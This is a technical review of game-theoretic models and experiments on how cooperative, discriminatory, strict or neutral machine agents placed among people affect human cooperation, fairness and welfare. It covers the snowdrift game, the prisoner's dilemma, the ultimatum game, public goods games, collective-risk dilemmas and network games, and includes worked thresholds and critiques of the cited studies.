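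Guo and colleagues present this as a surprising way to promote cooperation. It does raise the share of people who cooperate, but it doesn't make anyone better off. As long as people can adjust, q stays at 5/7, and a person's earnings depend only on q and their own choice. People earn about 0.86 whether the population has no machines, 2/7 defecting machines, or half cooperative machines. Once people can no longer adjust, adding defecting machines lowers their earnings and adding cooperative ones raises them. When cooperative machines make up 80% of the population, every person defects and earns 0.96.

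In a snowdrift game, human cooperation is a poor measure of whether the machines help, because people who cooperate less when machines do the work may be better off. A cooperative agent is also entry-resilient in this game, since a lone adopter earns 0.86, the same as everyone else.

### When people also copy machines

In the replicator equation, people copy only other people. Guo and colleagues also tried the copying rule described earlier and let people copy machines as well. The results resemble those above when imitation is strong, but when it is weak, cooperative machines raise human cooperation in all three games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

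The snowdrift game shows how much depends on this choice. Solving their equations for a population that is half machines, with machines that cooperate either 90% or 10% of the time, gives:

| | Machines mostly cooperate | Machines mostly defect |
|---|---|---|
| **People copy only people** | 53% of people cooperate and people earn 0.86 | 100% cooperate and people earn 0.78 |
| **People also copy machines (β = 1)** | 87% cooperate and people earn 0.96 | 22% cooperate and people earn 0.28 |

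A designer who added defecting machines to encourage cooperation would be relying on people not to copy them. If people did copy the machines, their earnings would fall to about a third of what they were before. Cooperative machines don't carry this risk in this game. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people copy machines.

If people meet only their neighbours in a network, the machines' positions can also matter. Guo and colleagues simulated a network with a few very well-connected members and found that ten machines in the best-connected positions could raise cooperation considerably in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, while ten placed at random made little difference.

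### How many Samaritans it takes

Booker and colleagues examined copying more closely in the prisoner's dilemma, using *Samaritan* machines, which always cooperate, and *discriminatory* machines, which cooperate with people who cooperate and defect against people who defect. Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024) developed the model further in *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*.

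In the donation game, a Samaritan gives b to everyone, so cooperators always earn c less than defectors. But Samaritans can still spread cooperation when others copy them, and they never switch to defection themselves, because their behaviour is fixed.

Suppose nearly everyone cooperates and a few defectors remain. A defector who considers changing almost always looks at a cooperator, and copies with probability 1/(1 + e^(βc)). A cooperating person who looks at a defector copies with the higher probability 1/(1 + e^(−βc)), which is e^(βc) times as large. If everyone were human, defection would therefore spread. But a share α of those who might look at the defector are machines that never change, which cuts the number of new defectors by the same share. Defection dies out if

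(1 − α)e^(βc) < 1, or α > 1 − e^(−βc)

The threshold share for universal human cooperation is therefore 1 − e^(−βc). Epidemiologists use a formula of the same form, 1 − 1/R₀, for the share of a population that must be immune to stop a disease from spreading. In other versions of the prisoner's dilemma, T − R replaces c, and this share is the least that can keep defectors from returning once everyone cooperates. (The general formula in the preprint by Booker and colleagues reduces to this one, but the simplified version printed there is wrong.)

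With c = 1, the threshold is about 10% at β = 0.1 and 63% at β = 1. Below it, Samaritans still support some cooperation. The share of people who cooperate settles at

α / ((1 − α)(e^(βc) − 1))

A population with 5% Samaritans settles at about 50% human cooperation at β = 0.1, but at β = 5 human cooperation is below 1% even with 40% Samaritans. Booker and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations on two kinds of network, where Samaritans produced high cooperation at β = 0.1 but barely prevented universal defection at β = 5.

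Neither formula depends on the size of the benefit, b. Samaritans give the benefit to defectors as well as cooperators, so a very valuable benefit does no more to change people's behaviour than one just worth its cost.

### Machines that discriminate

A discriminatory machine works the other way round. Nobody can learn cooperation by watching it, because a defector who meets one sees it defect. But it does change payoffs. A cooperator pays c in every encounter and receives b extra whenever the partner is a machine, which happens with probability α. Cooperation pays better than defection if

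αb > c, or α > c/b

Tit-for-tat resists a lone defector under the same kind of condition, w > c/b, where w is the chance of another round. In both cases, an act of cooperation costs c and brings back b with some probability. Tit-for-tat returns the favour in a later round, while the machine returns it immediately because it predicts what the person is about to do. Machines that mirror contributors in group projects use the same principle.

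At b = 3 and c = 1, a third of the population must be discriminatory machines before people start to cooperate. Cooperation takes over completely above this threshold and dies out below it. Unlike Samaritans, discriminatory machines in an infinite population support no partial cooperation. Imitation strength affects how quickly people change strategies, but not the threshold.

The next table compares the shares needed for universal human cooperation when b = 2 and c = 1. The middle column applies when people can tell machines from people and ignore what the machines earn when deciding whether to copy them.

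| Imitation strength | Samaritans | Samaritans whose earnings people ignore | Discriminatory machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 10% | 9% | 50% |
| **0.5** | 39% | 33% | 50% |
| **1** | 63% | 48% | 50% |
| **5** | 99% | 66% | 50% |

Samaritan machines promote cooperation only if people sometimes copy others who earn less. People often do this when imitation is weak, so a few Samaritans can have a large effect. When imitation is strong, people rarely do, and the Samaritans only raise defectors' earnings. Discriminatory machines make cooperators earn more than defectors, but only when there are many such machines. Fewer Samaritans than discriminatory machines are needed as long as βc is below −ln(1 − c/b), which is 0.69 when b is twice c and 0.22 when b is five times c. As the benefit b grows relative to c, this threshold falls, so discriminatory machines become the type needed in smaller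 numbers at weaker levels of imitation.

The middle column also explains why Zimmaro and colleagues find that cooperation increases when people who can identify machines ignore the machines' earnings. A Samaritan earns little among defectors, so people who consider its earnings have a reason not to copy it. If they ignore its earnings, they copy it half the time, however strongly they respond to one another's payoffs. The threshold then never rises above two thirds.

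This assumption is rather generous, though, because people who know that a machine was programmed to cooperate could just as easily conclude that its behaviour is no guide to their own.

### Three machines or ten per cent?

Booker and colleagues also calculated results for a finite population of 100 people, where Samaritans appear much more effective. With b = 2 and c = 1, their formulas imply that three Samaritans are enough at β = 0.1 to make universal cooperation more common in the long run than universal defection. About 60 are needed at β = 1. With discriminatory machines, the same result requires 102, whatever the value of β.

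By this measure, Samaritans still beat discriminatory machines at β = 1, although the previous table ranks them the other way round. The finite-population method includes only the two uniform states and how often each replaces the other, because it assumes that new behaviour appears so rarely that the population always becomes uniform before the next change. With 60 Samaritans at β = 1, the share of people who cooperate would tend to hover around a third. It could eventually reach 100% by chance, but that could take far longer than any real population has, and the next defector to appear would tend to spread again. The thresholds in the table are a better guide to what a government or platform would see within a useful time.

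### Knowing what the other player will do

A discriminatory machine has to know in advance what a stranger will do, but a one-shot game without reputations doesn't provide that information. Booker and colleagues assume that the machine always knows, and list this assumption among the limits of their model.

Mistakes are expensive. Suppose the machine reads each partner correctly with probability a. It then gives b to a cooperator with probability a and to a defector with probability 1 − a, so the threshold rises from c/b to

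c / (b(2a − 1))

With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold rises from 50% for a perfectly accurate machine to 62.5% for one that is right 90% of the time. At 75% accuracy, the threshold reaches 100%, so no mixture of people and machines is enough. With b = 5, 75% accuracy raises the threshold from 20% to 40%, which is harder to reach but still possible. Samaritans avoid this problem because they need no information about anyone.

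Programs could reveal their intentions by publishing their instructions. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested this with strategies written in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, decides whether to share a sum or take it, and can base the decision on the text of the other player's strategy. A language model reads both texts and determines what the dictator's strategy requires. In tournaments, strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters consistently did best. Always sharing and always taking were both weakly dominated, meaning that for each, another strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against some.

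That is encouraging for encounters between software agents, as long as each agent follows the instructions it publishes. It helps less when a machine meets a person, who has no instructions to publish and may not have decided yet what to do.

### Would anyone want to own one?

Because the machines in these models are planted, the owner's choice is missing, but the donation game's payoffs are enough to fill some of the gap. Suppose that all the people defect and that discriminatory machines recognise one another as cooperators:

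| | Owner of a machine earns | Person who defects earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Samaritans** | αb − c | αb |
| **Discriminatory machines** | α(b − c) | 0 |

A Samaritan's owner always earns c less than a neighbour without one, and a lone owner loses c in every encounter. People would abandon such machines unless somebody paid for them. A lone owner of a perfect discriminatory machine earns nothing, the same as without it, so the machine is entry-resilient. Once the machine can meet others like it, its owner earns more than neighbours without one, and adoption can spread from a very small share.

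This advantage also depends on accuracy. At 90% accuracy with b = 2 and c = 1, a lone owner loses 0.1 per encounter by mistakenly cooperating with defectors. Owners do better than their neighbours only when more than an eighth of the population has a machine. This threshold is far below the 62.5% needed to make people themselves cooperate. The machines could therefore spread for a long time without making anyone else more cooperative.

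### Machines that refuse unfair offers

Selective machines can also work by refusing people's offers. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a receiver part of a sum of money. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. A purely self-interested receiver would accept any offer above zero, but in experiments people often refuse unfair ones.

Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*. The two groups never switch roles, as employers and job applicants rarely do. Proposers offer either half the money or a tenth. Lenient receivers accept either offer, while strict receivers refuse a tenth. People copy other people and machines in their own role.

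A few strict machine receivers did more for fairness than a few generous machine proposers. At an imitation strength of β = 0.1, a single strict machine led both human proposers and human receivers to become fair, while a single generous machine did so only for the proposers. At high imitation strengths, generous machines had no effect.

Generous machines have the same weakness as Samaritans. A human proposer's earnings depend entirely on the receivers, so a generous machine proposer can't make fair offers more profitable. It also gives half the money to strict and lenient receivers alike, so it doesn't reward strictness. It can influence people only by setting an example. A strict receiver makes unfair offers less profitable by refusing them. A fair offer always earns the proposer 0.5, while an unfair one earns 0.9 if accepted and nothing if refused, so fair offers pay better once more than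 four ninths of receivers refuse unfair ones.

Once all proposers are fair, strict and lenient receivers earn the same, so strict receivers can disappear by chance, as tit-for-tat players can among unconditional cooperators. Strict machines help here too, because they never become lenient and people sometimes copy them.

Song and colleagues then tried discriminating proposers, which offer each receiver only the minimum that receiver will accept. Strict receivers get half the money from them and lenient ones get a tenth, so receivers earn more by being strict. At β = 100, they report that about 8 of these machines are enough to make both human groups fair, compared with about 58 strict machine receivers.

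Those two numbers look too low. With 58 strict machines beside 100 lenient people, an unfair offer earns 0.57 on average, more than the 0.5 from a fair one. Fair offers earn more only with more than 80 machines. Among unfair human proposers, being strict earns more than being lenient only with more than 25 discriminating machines. At β = 100 people almost never copy someone who earns less, so these payoffs should largely decide the outcome. The calculation at this β also compares probabilities below 10⁻²⁵⁰, close to the smallest numbers that standard computer arithmetic can represent. The exact counts therefore deserve little weight, but their ranking holds, since 25 is far fewer than 80.

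The discriminating proposer was less reliable across other settings. It produced almost complete fairness in about half the combinations of payoffs, imitation strengths and machine numbers that Song and colleagues tried. Generous and strict machines did so in 88% of combinations, but that test allowed up to 100 of each kind, so it often used more machines.

When a strict machine refuses an offer of a tenth, its owner loses that tenth and the proposer loses the other nine tenths. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the cost of deploying machines, which they say could reduce overall welfare even when fairness improves.

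Offering each receiver the least they will accept is the most profitable way to play, so even a completely selfish owner would want a discriminating proposer, and the machine would be entry-resilient. It makes the population fairer by exploiting people who accept low offers until enough of them start refusing. The model doesn't include people who can't afford to refuse a low offer, and they might keep accepting.

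### When some people gain more than others

So far, everyone in the same role has had the same payoffs. If benefits are unequal, two people who meet can be playing different games. Suppose a strong person and a weak person share a task that costs 1 in total, split equally if both work. If at least one of them works, the strong person gets a benefit of 1.5 and the weak person gets 0.8. The strong person would work alone rather than leave the task undone, so this is a snowdrift game for them. The weak person would lose by working alone and would gain more by free-riding than by sharing the work, so it is a prisoner's dilemma for them.

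If half the people are strong, half are weak, and they respond only to payoffs, all the strong people work and none of the weak ones do. If machines that always work then make up a fifth of the population, the weak people still don't work, and a quarter of the strong people stop. The chance of meeting a partner who works stays at one half, so nobody's earnings change. The machines only replace work that strong people were already doing, so their owners may see no reason to pay for them.

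The difficulty remains when encounters are repeated. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (2025) combined evolutionary game theory with simulations of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and snowdrift games, but did not model machine players. Cooperation declined in both games as power became more unequal. Strategies that accounted for who had more power gained an advantage only in the snowdrift game, so an agent that adjusts to its partner's power may help in only one of these games.

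## Group projects in which some contributors are machines

A machine that meets one person at a time can withhold its help from a defector. This is harder in a group project, such as a flood defence, where everyone, including people who contribute nothing, benefits from whatever the machine contributes.

Economists study such projects with the *public goods game*. Each member of a group either contributes 1 to a common pot or keeps it. The pot is then multiplied by a multiplication factor r, and all members share it equally, whether or not they contributed. In a group with k others, a player who contributes 1 gets back r/(k + 1), and so gains only if r is larger than k + 1. The group as a whole gains whenever r is larger than 1. In a group of five with r = 3, a contribution is worth 3 to the group, of which the contributor gets 0.6.

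### Three rules for the machines

Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated 1,024 adaptive players over 10,000 generations. Each player had a probability of contributing, and players who earned more left more copies of themselves. In each game, one central player faced four others, and machines replaced a share ρ of those four. Hintze and Adami compared three rules for the machines.

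Machines that always contribute don't change the players' behaviour. They add the same amount to everyone's earnings, so contributing still raises a player's own earnings only if r is above 5. In one-shot games, Samaritans could spread cooperation because people sometimes copied them, but here players inherit their behaviour only from other players.

Under another rule, the central player decides how often the surrounding machines contribute. Players evolved to make their machines always contribute, since they gained r/5 from each machine's contribution and gave up nothing. They still defected themselves whenever r was below 5. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver who can program other cars to give way and loses nothing when they wait. In the simulation, the rule left the players' threshold unchanged and raised total contributions, although *Can AI make society less selfish?*, Michigan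 State University's news release about the study, describes it as making matters worse.

Only the third rule, mirroring, changed what the players did. If the central player contributes, so do the machines, and if the player defects, so do they. By contributing, the player therefore adds 1 + ρk to the pot instead of 1, which makes contributing worthwhile if

r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1)

In a group of five, this threshold falls from 5 without machines to 2.5 when a quarter of the other members are machines, 1.67 when half are, and 1 when all are. At that point the dilemma has gone, because anything that benefits the group also benefits the player. The simulations matched the formula. (With only two players, it is the threshold share c/b for discriminatory machines in another form.)

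### Who pays for the mirroring

The threshold falls only because somebody else pays for the machines' contributions. If the central player had to pay for them, contributing would cost 1 + ρk and return r(1 + ρk)/(k + 1), and the threshold would go back to k + 1. Hintze and Adami don't examine who pays, because they count only the central player's earnings.

Suppose r = 2 and a group consists of one person who contributes, two machines that mirror this person, and two people who don't contribute. The pot of 3 becomes 6, and everyone gets 1.2. The contributor and the machines' owners are each 0.2 better off than if nobody had contributed, while the two free-riders are each 1.2 better off. As long as people contribute only when they gain by it, a mirroring machine won't leave its owner worse off than before. But an owner who sees what the free-riders earned has a reason to switch the machine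 off.

### Mirroring a choice that nobody has seen yet

Everyone chooses at the same time, so a mirroring machine, like a discriminatory one, has to know a player's choice in advance. Hintze and Adami give each machine the central player's probability of contributing, but don't explain how a real machine would learn it.

In some projects the machine could move second, like an employer who matches staff donations to charity. In a project with many rounds, it could copy what the player did in the previous round. A contribution then brings a response only if another round follows, which happens with continuation probability w, so the threshold becomes (k + 1)/(wρk + 1). If half the others in a group of five are machines, the threshold rises from 1.67 to 1.79 when w is 0.9 and to 2.5 when w is 0.5, so the delay matters little in long projects.

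Deciding whom to mirror is harder. Each simulated game has one central player, but a real group of five with two machines contains three people, who may all contribute different amounts. If the machines match the people's average contribution, each person has only a third of the influence over them. The threshold for r then equals the number of people in the group, which is 4 with one machine, 3 with two and 2 with three. Hintze and Adami's formula gives 2.5, 1.67 and 1.25, so a few mirroring machines are much less effective when they have to respond to everybody.

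Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested a matching machine of this kind with real people. In their online experiment, 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. Participants saw the group's total contribution but not how much each member gave.

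The bot's strategy made little or no difference to people's contributions, which declined gradually in all conditions. This isn't strong evidence against mirroring, because the multiplication factor was only 1.5. Each token a person contributed returned 0.375 tokens to them at once and, with the matching bot, up to about 0.125 more in later rounds, so people lost at least half of what they gave. Even if a machine had mirrored one person instantly, that person would have needed a factor of 2 to break even in a group of this size.

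In Mutzner and colleagues' groups, a bot that always contributed everything didn't noticeably raise people's contributions. This counts against another hope, that people will contribute more simply because a machine does. There was some reason to expect that they would, since many people like to match what others give. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) asked participants in a one-shot public goods game how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Between 73% and 80% gave more when the others gave more.

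Atella-Suri and Kube also found that AI can reduce contributions without making any decisions. Participants who learned that other members of their group might consult AI before deciding contributed an average of 7.39 of their 20 tokens, compared with 9.53 in groups where nobody could use AI. The difference was barely statistically significant. If the effect is real, partial adoption of AI reduces contributions in a way that the models do not include.

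### When the group has to reach a target

In many projects, contributions are worth little until there are enough of them. For example, a dike that stops halfway along the river protects nobody. The *collective-risk dilemma* is a game that models such projects. Each member of a group starts with some money and decides whether to contribute part of it. If at least M members contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a known probability, called the *risk*, that disaster strikes and everyone loses everything.

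*The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models this game with groups of six in which at least three members must contribute. It represents people as adaptive players and machines as fixed agents. Each member starts with 1, and contributing costs 0.1.

A contribution helps the person who makes it only if it brings the group up to its target. At a risk of 90%, it is worth making if its chance of doing so is more than one in nine. Machines that always contribute change this chance. If a group of six needs three contributors and two of its members are such machines, the four people need only one contributor among them.

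The equations in the model allow a rough calculation of the results for a very large population that responds only to payoffs:

| | People who contribute, 90% risk | Groups that succeed, 90% risk | People who contribute, 20% risk | Groups that succeed, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Six people** | 72% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| **Four people** | 96% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| **Four people and two machines** | 52% | 95% | 21% | 60% |

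Terrucha and colleagues call the pattern at high risk *compensation*, in which people give less because machines give more. Conversely, if the two machines never contribute, the four people are in the same position as four people on their own, and 96% of them contribute instead of 72%.

When the risk is high, whether the machines help depends on which group they are compared with. If two machines replace two people in a group of six, success stays at about 95%. If two machines join a group of four people, success falls from 99% to 95%, even though both machines always contribute. Terrucha and colleagues simulated a population of 100 and also found that adding a few cooperative machines can reduce success when the risk is high and the people could have reached the target themselves.

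At low risk, the machines clearly help. With a 20% risk, people on their own don't contribute, because the chance that one contribution will decide the outcome is never large enough to justify its cost. With two machines in the group, a single person can reach the target, and 60% of groups succeed.

At high risk, the machines also have an advantage that the table doesn't show. Groups without machines reach those high success rates only if enough people contribute at the start, about 13% in groups of six and 22% in groups of four. Below that, contributions die out, as cooperation does in a stag hunt. With two machines in every group, people start contributing even if nobody did before. The problem becomes more like a snowdrift game, in which somebody is always willing to contribute.

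### What compensation does to people and owners

People who compensate often benefit from it. At 90% risk, people average 0.88 in groups of six people and 0.90 in groups with two machines, because they face the same danger but contribute less to avoid it.

This improvement leaves the machines' owners worse off. Once people have adjusted, an owner whose machine always contributes ends up with 0.85, less than before and less than the people in the same group. The first owner to enter a population where nobody contributes also loses. A single machine can't bring a group to its target, so its owner contributes 0.1 and faces the same risk as before. Average earnings there are only 0.1, so the contribution uses them up. An always-contributing agent is therefore not entry-resilient in such a population, although two or three in the same group could make everyone much safer.

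Three machines that always contribute reach the target without help, so people stop contributing and every group succeeds. With four machines and two people, the people couldn't reach the target on their own, and success depends entirely on the machines.

This is risky if the machines sometimes fail. Terrucha and colleagues also modelled machines that contribute with a fixed probability, assuming that either all the machines in a group contribute or none do. Suppose three people work with three machines that contribute 80% of the time. A person's contribution matters only when the machines fail and both of the other people contribute. At 90% risk, contributing is worthwhile only if about three quarters of people do it, compared with one third if the three people had no machines. If fewer contribute at first, people eventually stop contributing and a fifth of the groups miss their target.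 Terrucha and colleagues found a similar drop in success when machines were reliable enough for people to depend on but not reliable enough to do the job alone.

### Experiments in which people delegate

The machines' behaviour is fixed in the model, but when people choose or program the agents, it depends on what those people want. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) studied this case in a Brussels laboratory in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. Each member of a group of six had 40 units of money and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 in total, it faced a 90% risk of losing everything.

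| | Participants | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People play for themselves** | 72 | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| **Everyone chooses one of five agents** | 90 | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| **Everyone programs an agent** | 48 | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| **Three people play with three agents** | 48 | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment, because its owner chooses a plan in advance and can't abandon it in anger when someone else gives too little. That is plausible, but the experiments included few groups. In total, 20 of the 23 delegating groups succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 groups of people, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The groups of people also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to play or delegate.

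About 41% of the agents that people programmed were compensators, which contribute more when the rest of the group gives too little. Another 31% always gave the fair share of 2 units per round. Only about 10% were reciprocators, which contribute more when others do, and 8% never contributed.

People who write their own agents often write compensators, which contribute more when others contribute less, and mostly don't write the mirroring machines that Hintze and Adami recommend. Compensators make sense when the group has a target to reach, because they can rescue a group that is falling behind. But they also rescue the free-riders in that group and give them no reason to change.

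The groups of three people and three agents come closest to partial adoption. Their agents came from successful groups in the programming treatment, and participants knew that some members were agents, but not which ones. These groups succeeded about as often as all-human groups. Terrucha and colleagues point out that the people in them earned more on average, as expected if the agents compensate for people. In the successful groups, the agents contributed about 8% more than the people did.

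### A larger test with less encouraging results

A later experiment with 460 people in 115 groups of four didn't repeat the success of delegation. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) used a target of 80 and a risk of 50%. Participants again had 40 units and ten rounds. They either played for themselves or filled in a table setting how an agent would respond to the others' average contribution in the previous round. The agent could also switch to a second set of responses when the group's total reached a chosen level.

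The lower risk makes cooperation less attractive. A person who gives a fair share of 20 keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody gives anything, each person has an even chance of keeping 40, which is also worth 20 on average. At 90% risk, that average would be only 4.

In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves reached the target (84%), compared with 42 of the 71 groups that used agents (59%). The difference came mainly from the condition in which players could contribute 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 per round, where 91% of groups playing for themselves succeeded, compared with about half of those using agents. When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, the success rates didn't differ significantly.

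With three options, the groups using agents contributed 92 on average, well over the target, so selfish owners don't explain the agents' failures. But the groups' totals varied widely, so some wasted money while others fell short. People who play the game themselves can watch the total and make up a small shortfall in the last rounds, but an agent can do this only if its owner anticipated the situation when filling in the table.

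After the first game, participants learned that they would play again with the same group, and owners could reprogram their agents. Owners whose groups had failed raised their contributions, while those whose groups had succeeded lowered them. When groups playing without agents failed, their members tended to give less the second time, although there were only seven such groups. Terrucha and colleagues conclude that delegation can help sustain cooperation over time, because people who delegate treat failure as a mistake to correct rather than a betrayal.

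The change in contributions supports that explanation, but the success rates don't yet show a benefit. With five options, 91% of the groups playing for themselves succeeded in the second game too, and groups using agents again did significantly worse. It would take more than two games to find out whether agents eventually do better than people. The two experiments also differ in group size and risk, so the better results from Brussels may apply to larger groups facing greater risk.

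Neither experiment let participants decide whether to delegate or measured how many people would adopt an agent. When Fernández Domingos and colleagues asked afterwards, most participants who had used an agent said they would rather play for themselves next time. Those who had programmed their own agent were more often willing to delegate again than those who had picked a ready-made one. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on humans and machines, suggests that unequal earnings may explain the reluctance. Earnings varied more when people used agents, and an owner who saw others giving less couldn't step in before the game ended.

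## Bots placed in social networks

In those experiments, researchers chose who was in each group, so nobody could get away from a free-rider. In everyday life, people deal mostly with the same friends, colleagues and neighbours, and can sometimes drop one or find another. This gives cooperative machines two more ways to help. They can take up places in people's networks, which changes who gains from whom, or they can help people change partners. The evidence for the first is mostly mathematics and simulation, but researchers have tested the second with real people.

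### Why clusters protect cooperators

People who copy their neighbours come to resemble them, so cooperators tend to be next to other cooperators even if nobody chooses partners. Inside such a cluster, cooperators mostly meet each other and get back much of the help they give, and only those at the edge lose to defectors. A small group of tit-for-tat players can enter a population of defectors for the same reason.

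Suppose everyone has k neighbours, plays the donation game with all of them, and either cooperates with all or defects against all. From time to time, a randomly chosen person copies a neighbour, and is slightly more likely to copy one who earns more. Take two of this person's neighbours, a cooperator and a defector. Both receive the same from the person between them. Among their other neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator than the defector has. The cooperator therefore receives b more but pays c to each of k neighbours, so cooperation does better in the long run if

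b > kc, or b/c > k

Clustering gives cooperators the benefit of one extra cooperating neighbour, however many neighbours people have, but cooperators give up more as their number of neighbours grows. Cooperation therefore does best where people have few neighbours.

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, found this pattern among real people in fixed networks. Cooperation stayed high when b/c was greater than k, but declined when b/c was smaller or when the researchers kept shuffling the players.

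### How many bots it takes

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, calculated whether bots could sustain cooperation when b/c is otherwise too low. They placed bots at random in the network, so that a share α of people's neighbours are bots. People copy only other people. The bots have fixed strategies and are of two kinds. *Neutral* bots neither give nor receive anything. *Tit-for-tat-like* bots cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. They respond at once rather than a round later, so they resemble the discriminatory machines in one-shot games more than true tit-for-tat players.

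The condition b > kc needs only small changes to include them. One of a cooperator's neighbours is the person who may copy them. Each of the other k − 1 is a bot with probability α. A neutral bot costs the cooperator nothing, so cooperation is favoured if

b > c[1 + (k − 1)(1 − α)]

A tit-for-tat-like bot costs the cooperator c like any other neighbour, but always returns b. The condition becomes

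b[1 + (k − 1)α] > kc

Solving for α gives the threshold shares that Fu and colleagues report:

- Tit-for-tat-like bots: ((c/b)k − 1)/(k − 1)
- Neutral bots: ((c/b)k − 1)/((c/b)(k − 1))

In their main example, people have four neighbours and c/(b − c) is 0.4, which makes b 3.5 times c. Without bots, cooperation requires a b/c ratio of 4, so it narrowly fails. The thresholds are 1/21, or about 5%, for tit-for-tat-like bots and 1/6, or about 17%, for neutral ones. At 17%, a person who might be copied has an average of 3.5 human neighbours, which is exactly the number at which a b/c ratio of 3.5 can support cooperation.

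The 5% figure is far below the 29% that discriminatory machines would need with the same b and c under random mixing, mostly because clustering already helps cooperation and leaves the bots only a small gap to close. If b is twice c, the thresholds rise to 33% and 67%. With more neighbours, clustering matters less and the tit-for-tat-like threshold approaches c/b, as under random mixing.

How people copy matters even more. In this model, a person who is about to change looks only at what the neighbours earn. Under the copying rule in the earlier sections, a person compares a neighbour's earnings with their own. When a cooperator and a defector compare earnings, the defector's earnings include b from that cooperator, which cancels the benefit of having one more cooperating neighbour. Repeating the calculation with this rule gives a threshold of (c/b)k/(k − 1) for tit-for-tat-like bots, or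 38% instead of 5%. Under it, neutral bots can't make cooperation favoured, whatever their share. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that real people may not change strategy in the way they assume.

### What the threshold means

Crossing the threshold means that more than half of the people cooperate, averaged over a very long time. It doesn't mean that everyone cooperates, or that cooperation lasts once it appears. New behaviour is rare in the model, so nearly all the time, everyone behaves the same way. At the threshold, the population spends about half its time with everyone cooperating and half with everyone defecting.

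The long-run results also come from very long simulations. Fu and colleagues simulated networks of 800 people and bots for four billion steps, with one person reconsidering at each step, so each person had at least five million chances to change.

The formulas also assume that payoffs hardly influence copying. In the simulations, a neighbour with the highest possible earnings was only about 1.4% more likely to be copied than one with the lowest. Samaritan machines in one-shot games lose their influence when payoffs strongly influence copying, and these results may not hold in that case either. Fu and colleagues leave that case to future work.

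### Why more bots can mean less cooperation

Adding bots beyond the threshold raises cooperation further, but only up to a point. In the simulations, cooperation peaked when bots filled 40 to 50% of the places in the network. For the same example, Fu and colleagues' formula gives these long-run shares of people who cooperate:

| Share of bots | 0% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
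| **Tit-for-tat-like** | 42% | 50% | 69% | 78% | 77% | 61% |
| **Neutral** | 42% | 45% | 51% | 55% | 56% | 53% |

The simulations agree well with the formula up to about 50% bots and less well above that, where few people are left.

Cooperation falls again because it spreads only when people choose whom to copy. A person with only one human neighbour can copy only that neighbour, however much the neighbour earns. This is true of about 16% of people with any human neighbours when the network is 40% bots, and about 69% when it is 80% bots. Bots also separate cooperators from one another and block the routes by which cooperation could reach defectors.

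With very many bots, cooperation falls towards 50% rather than zero, because earnings no longer affect what people do. Fu and colleagues warn that too many bots can erode cooperation, but this depends on people learning only by copying other people. They also studied versions in which people can copy bots. When 80% of the neighbours are tit-for-tat-like bots, cooperating earns far more than defecting, and a real person who tried both would probably notice. The peak is therefore a reasonable warning about interventions that depend on people influencing each other, but planners shouldn't rely on the 40 to 50% figure.

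Cooperation and welfare also do not always rise together, as in the snowdrift game. Suppose mutual cooperation with one neighbour is worth 1 to each person. Without bots, people earn about 1.7 on average. With 50% neutral bots, they cooperate more often but earn only about 1.1, because half of their neighbours give them nothing. With 40% tit-for-tat-like bots, they earn about 3.1.

Tit-for-tat-like and neutral bots would also suit owners differently. A tit-for-tat-like bot, like a discriminatory machine, would be entry-resilient if it always knew what its neighbours were doing. A neutral bot never loses or earns anything, so its owner gets no benefit from having neighbours. In the model, however, all the bots are planted in the network.

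### When a bot that gives nothing helps

An experiment with people gives some support to the idea that a useless neighbour can help others cooperate. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023) arranged players in rows of five. Each round, every player received 30 units, which had value only if the player gave them to a neighbour. In some groups, a bot that never gave anything replaced one player.

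On a seven-level scale, people's satisfaction rose from 0.59 to 1.10 when this bot was in the middle, and fell from 0.35 to −0.16 when it was one place from the middle. A bot in the middle leaves two pairs of people who can concentrate on each other, while a bot one place away leaves the person at the nearer end with no human neighbour.

Both differences were only just statistically significant, even in one-sided tests. The game also isn't a prisoner's dilemma, since players give away nothing they could have kept. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt results based on random placement, because the same bot helped in one position and did harm in another. Fu and colleagues simulated language-model agents in the best-connected positions, but say that finding the best positions remains difficult.

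### Bots that help people change partners

In all of these networks, the ties stay the same. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used bots that could help people change their ties. They recruited 1,024 people online and divided them into 64 groups of 16. People started with an average of 4.4 human neighbours and played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. In each round, they could either pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, or pay nothing.

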